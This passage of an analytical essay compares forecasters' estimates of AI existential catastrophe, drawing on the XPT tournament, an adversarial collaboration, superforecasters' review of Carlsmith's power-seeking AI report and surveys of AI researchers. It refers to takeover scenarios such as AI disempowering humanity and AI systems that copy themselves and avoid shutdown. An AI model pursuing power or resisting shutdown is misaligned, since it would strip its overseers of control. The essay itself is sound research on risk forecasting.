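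The concerned group changed its estimates more, but mostly not because of the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. The person with the highest estimate went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to AI taking control without wiping people out. Giving that outcome more weight lowers an estimate of existential catastrophe as the project defined it, but it wouldn't lower an estimate of takeover like Samotsvety's.

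### What the sceptics' steadiness can show

Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptical and worried forecasters for each other's best arguments, and the answers closely matched the arguments each group had given for itself. The sceptics could explain why an AI might seek power whatever its goals were, and why aligning it might be hard. They still thought that too many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen within a few decades. This counts against the idea that sceptics would become worried if they read the arguments.

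But the project probably understates how much studying AI risk changes a typical forecaster's view. All the sceptics had already taken part in the XPT without becoming worried. They also seem to have been more sceptical than most superforecasters. More than half of the superforecasters in the XPT would have met the 1% cut-off, but the chosen group started at a median of 0.10%. That is about a quarter of the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction, even though the group was forecasting existential catastrophe, a slightly broader outcome.

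The concerned group's forecasts can't show whether its members were worried before they studied AI risk. They had already studied the subject, some professionally, and anyone who had done the same reading but concluded that the danger was negligible would not have been invited. To learn how study had affected the members, the organisers would have needed their estimates from years earlier.

Committed opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory. We should therefore expect little movement from 22 people chosen for disagreeing, whether their views came from reading, temperament or friends.

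### Whose change of mind would count

The participants also forecast dozens of shorter-term events, most to be settled by 2030, and estimated how each would change their view of the risk. Of those to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves.

For the sceptics, the event was the median XPT superforecaster giving at least 5% for AI extinction in 2030. They gave this a 5% chance, and if it happened, their median estimate of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. For the concerned group, the event was at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halving their estimates. They gave this a 20% chance, and it would lower their median to 6%. To the typical participant, even these questions were worth only about 1% to 2% as much as learning whether AI would cause the catastrophe.

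The concerned group trusted superforecasters more than the sceptics trusted alignment researchers. A change of mind among superforecasters would have moved the concerned group somewhat, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question said a change of mind among alignment researchers wouldn't alter their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their current views weren't convincing, a change in those views might not be either.

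Participants may defer to their peers, or they may assume that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely. There was at least one case of plain deference, when a sceptic doubled their forecast because most of the others had given higher ones, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". (The same person had earlier cut it by more, so they ended below where they began.)

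Trust of this kind could amplify a small selection effect. Suppose two people start with similar estimates, and one happens to join an EA group while the other joins a forecasting tournament. If each gives more weight to the views of the people around them, their estimates could diverge over the years, although neither was especially worried or sceptical at first. A later survey would show a large difference in belief, and researchers might wrongly attribute all of it to who had joined each group.

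Evidence could also change the sceptics' forecasts, though argument mostly hadn't. They saw a 1% chance that evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group put the chance of that finding at 25%. If it happened, the sceptics' median forecast of AI catastrophe would again rise to 1%.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how fast the world changes. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that big changes are slow and that long chains of reasoning fail in practice, while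 the concerned tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

People may hold assumptions like these before they have read anything about AI. If so, selection on belief could begin with a general outlook rather than a fear of AI. Someone who expects rapid change will find the case for AI risk plausible, read more and perhaps join a group that discusses it. Their reading would then have made them worried, but only because their outlook already made them easy to persuade.

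### Superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report

A fairer test of how reading about AI risk affects forecasters would use skilled forecasters not chosen for their opinions of AI. Good Judgment, the company that continues Tetlock's forecasting project, recruited such a group to review Carlsmith's report, which Samotsvety had also discussed. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund prompted the review in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, took over the funding with a $231,000 contract.

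Good Judgment's published list includes at least ten superforecasters labelled as AI experts and at least eight labelled as non-experts. They first answered alone, and many wrote reviews. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. The table shows the final medians for Carlsmith's six steps, next to Carlsmith's original estimates and those of Samotsvety's Eli Lifland. Lifland estimated the risk by 2100, while the others used 2070.

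| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, strategic AI becomes possible and affordable | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| It permanently disempowers all of humanity | 5% | 40% | 80% |
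| This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| All six steps, multiplied | 0.2% | 5% | 35% |

The superforecasters' overall median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. The median of a product need not equal the product of the medians, and people may give a different number after thinking through a chain of steps than they would give directly.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Multiplying the probabilities for those steps gives 42% for the superforecasters, 21% for Carlsmith and 51% for Lifland. Doing the same for the last three steps gives 0.5% for the superforecasters, 25% for Carlsmith and 68% for Lifland. Almost all of the disagreement between the superforecasters and Lifland is therefore about what happens after dangerous systems exist, and the fifth step alone accounts for more than half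 of it. The sixth step is partly a question of ethics, since people can agree about what an AI would do to humanity but disagree about whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

These reviewers already knew that AI might become powerful and that it might be difficult to control, but they thought people would probably stop the damage from spreading. It is therefore hard to attribute their low estimates to ignorance of the argument, though a critic could still say that they hadn't thought hard enough about the fifth step.

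Good Judgment also asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median was 6%. Samotsvety had given 38% on a similar question, nearly ten times the odds. Both groups had strong records and had worked through the same report, so reading it isn't enough to produce Samotsvety's estimate.

Reading Carlsmith's report could still have had some effect. The XPT superforecasters, who hadn't been asked to review it, gave 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. If reading the report explained the whole difference between that and the reviewers' 6%, it would account for about 45% of the gap in log-odds between the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety. The true share is surely smaller, because the 6% also covers an extra century and catastrophes that leave survivors, and many of the reviewers gave their final answers after GPT-4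 came out. Good Judgment doesn't seem to have collected estimates from the reviewers before they read the report, so there is no direct measure of its effect.

There may also have been some selection among the reviewers. A superforecaster who found the topic silly could turn the work down, as three did with the XPT, and Good Judgment evidently looked for some people with AI expertise. Both would tend to raise the estimates if interest and worry go together, but they can't explain why the estimates stayed so far below Samotsvety's.

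Carlsmith didn't change his view much either. He became somewhat more sceptical of it, but the written reviews hadn't changed his mind on the main points, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. His estimate had risen in the year after he wrote the report, which is weak evidence that study, or at least time, affects forecasts.

### Familiarity and concern among AI researchers

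Surveys of AI researchers cover more people, but they mostly compare different people at one point in time. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and about 10% replied. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

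Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew more about this idea were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

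Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, since a researcher who has never heard the standard reply to "just turn it off" may find the objection stronger than it is. But we would see the same correlation if reading had no effect, because people who already fear AI have more reason to look up instrumental convergence than people who think the fear is silly. The correlation of −0.23 is also weak, and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

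The ten or so safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. They came largely from one fellowship, the Cambridge ERA:AI programme, which people presumably join because they already care about AI risk. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, which is a plausible guess, they would create a correlation of about −0.18 on their own. Field also warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

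The survey contained a small experiment that avoids this problem. Field assigned respondents at random to read one of four short texts. Three were arguments that technology or AI could be dangerous, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article with no mention of AGI or existential risk. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. The reading took under five minutes, and the experiment could have detected only a large effect because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

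The much bigger 2023 survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, has the same ambiguity. Even if thinking about the subject caused the whole difference between researchers who had thought a lot about it and those who had thought little, it would explain only about 14% of the gap, in log-odds, between the XPT superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction and Samotsvety's for AI takeover.

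### The same people over time

Surveying the same people more than once can at least show whether their estimates rise after they learn something. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of this kind, taken over a single evening at the Harvard event. The estimates of people who had heard a little about AI risk before rose the most, by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 for those who had heard a great deal.

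First exposure to the arguments may therefore matter more than later study. That would help explain why the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration kept their views, since they had met the main arguments in the XPT the year before. It could also mean that influence raised estimates in EA groups without showing up in any study of forecasters, because members may have become worried when they first heard the arguments, long before anyone asked them for a probability.

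The audience's answers, however, don't suggest that more reading simply produces more worry. The well-read started out about as worried as the newcomers and ended up less worried, because the newcomers overtook them. Some newcomers might have become less worried within weeks, or after hearing a good critic, but nobody surveyed them again. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so the matched answers may leave out some who were unimpressed. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may also feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

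No published study appears to have followed people from their first encounter with AI risk to joining a forecasting group. LEAP comes closest to being able to do this, because it surveys the same panel every month. Its organisers could ask which members have read little about AI risk, give a random half of those members a long report and the strongest replies to it, and compare the two halves a year later. They could also record who chose to keep reading and whether those people had been more worried at the start.

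## Whether forecasting skill explains the gap

Reading and debate did little to narrow the gap between sceptical and worried forecasters' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. The gap may exist because one group is better at forecasting. If so, more accurate forecasters should give systematically different estimates from less accurate ones, within each group as well as between groups.

Suppose the best and worst superforecasters give the same estimates, and so do the best and worst experts. Then a difference in average skill between the two groups wouldn't explain why their estimates differ. As a rough formula:

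gap due to skill = d × r × σ

Here d is the difference in average accuracy between the groups, in standard deviations; r is the correlation between accuracy and risk estimates within the groups; and σ is the standard deviation of the risk estimates in log-odds. If d or r is zero, skill explains none of the gap.

### Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The organisers scored the forecasts on these questions that year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. It gives differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread among participants' scores.

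The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These results imply that skill can explain only a small part of the gap between the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates was 0.3, which is generous, and that the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.8 in log-odds, as Samotsvety's range suggested for its members. Skill would then account for about 5% of the gap, and even a perfect correlation would account for only about 15%.

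Luck makes both inputs uncertain. With groups of this size, the true difference in accuracy could be as large as half a standard deviation, which would raise the 5% to about 13%. Luck also makes correlations look weaker than they are. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.2. The organisers would probably have noticed a correlation of that size among all 169 participants, but not among the 30 or so AI experts alone.

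The public's forecasts don't fit a skill explanation either. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet they gave AI extinction a 2% chance, slightly less than the AI experts did. If poor forecasting led to high estimates of AI risk, the public's estimates should have been far above the experts'.

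A more serious problem is that the 38 questions favored forecasts of little change. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which is partly why individual superforecasters and experts both failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. That rule would give AI catastrophe a probability of zero, so doing well on such questions is weak evidence for a low estimate.

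Samotsvety and Metaculus weren't part of this comparison, but both have good records, and Samotsvety recruited largely on past accuracy. The blogger Scott Alexander singled out both after his 2023 forecasting contest. Both have given higher estimates of AI risk than the XPT superforecasters. But some of their accuracy comes from combining many people's forecasts. In the XPT, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference between the best and worst groups.

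### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters did clearly worse than experts on the main AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
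| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four tests weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 3. If they had been independent, the factor would be about 65, found by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each row and multiplying the ratios. The experts were also surprised, since on average they gave the outcomes only about a one in four chance.

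The experts' advantage may have come from a general expectation of rapid technological change rather than from knowing more about AI. The same expectation hurt experts on climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. However, the climate and AI specialists were mostly different people, so this doesn't show that any individual expected rapid change in everything.

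The superforecasters made errors on AI in more than one project. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a project in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low, which makes their errors harder to attribute to bad luck.

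### Newer tests of people who follow AI closely

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered were mostly junior, and nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI. About three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

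| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
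| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(On SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath, a new OpenAI model, o3, raised the starting scores to about 72% and 24% while the survey was open.)

People worried about AI can evidently forecast its progress well. They were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, so they didn't systematically exaggerate. They also judged their own uncertainty well on the benchmarks, where about four in five of their 80% ranges contained the result, but only 58% of their ranges for revenue did.

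But the survey doesn't show that its respondents forecast better than generalists, because no group of superforecasters answered the same questions. The XPT participants also had to forecast about three years ahead, while the survey's respondents had to forecast only one.

Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmark forecasts, but chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.39). The write-up doesn't compare accuracy by concern about catastrophe, although the organisers seem to have the data to do it. About 105 people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or less, and 316 put it higher. With groups of that size, the organisers could probably detect a difference in accuracy of a third of a standard deviation. They could make the same comparison with the follow-up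 survey for 2026, announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

LEAP allows a more direct comparison, since experts and superforecasters answer the same questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published accuracy scores for the panel. The early signs are that both groups are still too cautious. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3.4 for experts. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

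The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute soon concluded from newer results that the forecast was a substantial underestimate.

### From AI progress to catastrophe

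Someone who forecasts AI progress well has shown skill at only part of forecasting a catastrophe. AI could pass every test in the tables above without anyone losing control of it. That also depends on whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, how governments and companies will respond, and whether people can contain the damage. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave higher probabilities than he did to the early steps of his argument, and much lower probabilities to the later ones.

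AI company leaders show how different the two kinds of forecast are. According to Todd, they were the only group he scored that mostly overestimated the pace of recent progress, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Few people would conclude from this record that company leaders are the best judges of whether their products will kill everyone.

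The survey after the XPT helps estimate how much the superforecasters' slower timelines mattered. Respondents gave the probability of human extinction if AGI or explosive economic growth arrived by 2070. Explosive growth meant a year in which the world economy was more than 15% larger than in any previous year. Hadshar reports the answers of 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts.

| Extinction by | Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of the odds |
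|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | None (AI extinction only) | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| 2100 | Explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.1 |
| 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |
| 2200 | Explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

If forecasters assume AGI by 2070, the gap in log-odds shrinks by only about 16%, so by that measure even perfect forecasts of when AGI will arrive would leave most of the disagreement in place. If they assume explosive growth, the gap shrinks by about half, which would make forecasts of AI's economic effects much more important. The experts gave a lower estimate under explosive growth than under AGI, perhaps because they took a booming economy as a sign that things are going well, or because the median of 23 answers is unstable.

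Moving the deadline to 2200 shrinks the gap further. The superforecasters may have expected a disaster to take longer to unfold, in which case their tendency to underestimate the speed of AI progress could have lowered their estimates for 2100. But the follow-up questions didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction, so some of the increase in their estimate from 1% to 3% may reflect another century of risk from nuclear weapons and pandemics.

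The speed of AI progress could also matter in a way these questions don't measure. If AI improves faster than people expect, governments and companies have less time to prepare, so someone who underestimates progress may also overestimate how well humanity will respond. That is a good reason to distrust the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, though we can't infer from it how much higher the right number is.

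Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI progress without becoming pessimistic about its effects. In the spring 2026 survey, their median forecast was that AI would be able to do eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. Yet 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Expecting fast progress therefore doesn't require expecting disaster, although someone who expects a good outcome can still give catastrophe a 5% chance.

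### Predicting other people's forecasts

The best evidence that skill favours low estimates comes from intersubjective accuracy, a measure that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for. In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts for the years after 2030 and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. Those whose predictions were closest scored highest.

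The people with the highest scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. The table compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Outcome by 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Top fifth (16) | All AI experts (29–30) | Top fifth (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

This pattern appears within both groups, as a skill explanation predicts. The top-scoring fifths of the two groups also disagreed less with each other. In log-odds, the gap between them was only about half the gap between the whole groups for extinction, and about a quarter for catastrophe. But it is unclear whether people who predict others well are also better at predicting catastrophes.

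Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why they might be. If I know that the other forecasters are capable and hard-working, my best guess at what they will say is also my best guess at the truth. In their model, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the others' average, with weight π. The forecast that suits this person best is

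f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone has unbiased information, a forecaster's own estimate matches the one they expect from others, and they report it honestly. If the two estimates differ, the forecaster shifts their report towards what they expect others to say. For example, someone who believes 20%, expects others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about reporting their own belief would report 5.75%. The XPT reduced this temptation by asking for people's own forecasts separately.

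Agreement alone isn't enough, because forecasters could also win by all making the same lazy guess. Karger and colleagues show that forecasters win through honest effort if at least one of them always works hard, the others know it, and everyone expects careful study to lead to the same answer. XPT participants studied AI extinction carefully and reached very different answers, so the last assumption fails on a question where the measure would be most useful.

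They also tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. The questions were about Covid-19, the weather, share prices and similar matters at the end of that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. People trying to match the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, with median error scores of −0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better. The lottery group scored −0.34. On a broader measure that covered people's whole range of uncertainty, direct rewards for accuracy worked slightly better.

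The method worked there because the panel was good at those questions. The superforecasters' own median score was −0.87, so people who tried to agree with them were trying to match forecasts that were usually close to the truth. Nobody knows whether the XPT's participants are close to the truth about AI extinction, and using their agreement to show that they are would be circular.

High scores in the XPT could partly reflect having views close to the majority's. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose views are near the median will usually predict it well. Superforecasters beat the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

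Closeness to the majority fits the catastrophe figures well, since the top fifth of both groups gave estimates near the superforecasters' median. It fits the extinction figures less well. If the best scorers were those nearest the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the top superforecasters should have given about that figure, but they gave less than a quarter of it. They may have been better forecasters. They may also have been more comfortable with tiny probabilities, which would have helped them predict other participants' answers about asteroids and volcanoes while lowering their own estimates for AI. With only 16 superforecasters and five experts, chance could also account for some of the difference.

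The 38 resolved questions give another reason to doubt that forecasting skill explains the gap. People with higher intersubjective accuracy, who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. If this were because intersubjective accuracy measures general forecasting skill, near-term accuracy should also go with lower estimates, at least somewhat, but the two are almost unrelated. The link therefore doesn't seem to come from the skill that helps people forecast events a few years ahead.

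The participants most convinced of AI risk lost points by overestimating other people's long-range forecasts of it. Their own forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. That is possible, but most people worried about AI expect the danger to come from systems much more capable than today's, so they have no reason to give unusual near-term forecasts.

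AI Digest's forecasters made a similar mistake about other people. Most of them were worried about AI, and their median forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem was three times too high. The same forecasters predicted the benchmarks well, so people can misjudge how worried others are and still judge AI itself correctly.

LEAP uses a related kind of question, whose answer is determined by the panel's later opinions. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a critic objected that the launch report had treated predictions of how panelists would vote on AI scenarios as the probabilities of those scenarios. Predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from predicting a 55% chance that the candidate will win. The Institute changed the wording.

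The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the AI experts gave 0.35% and the superforecasters 0.01%, so if none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.003.
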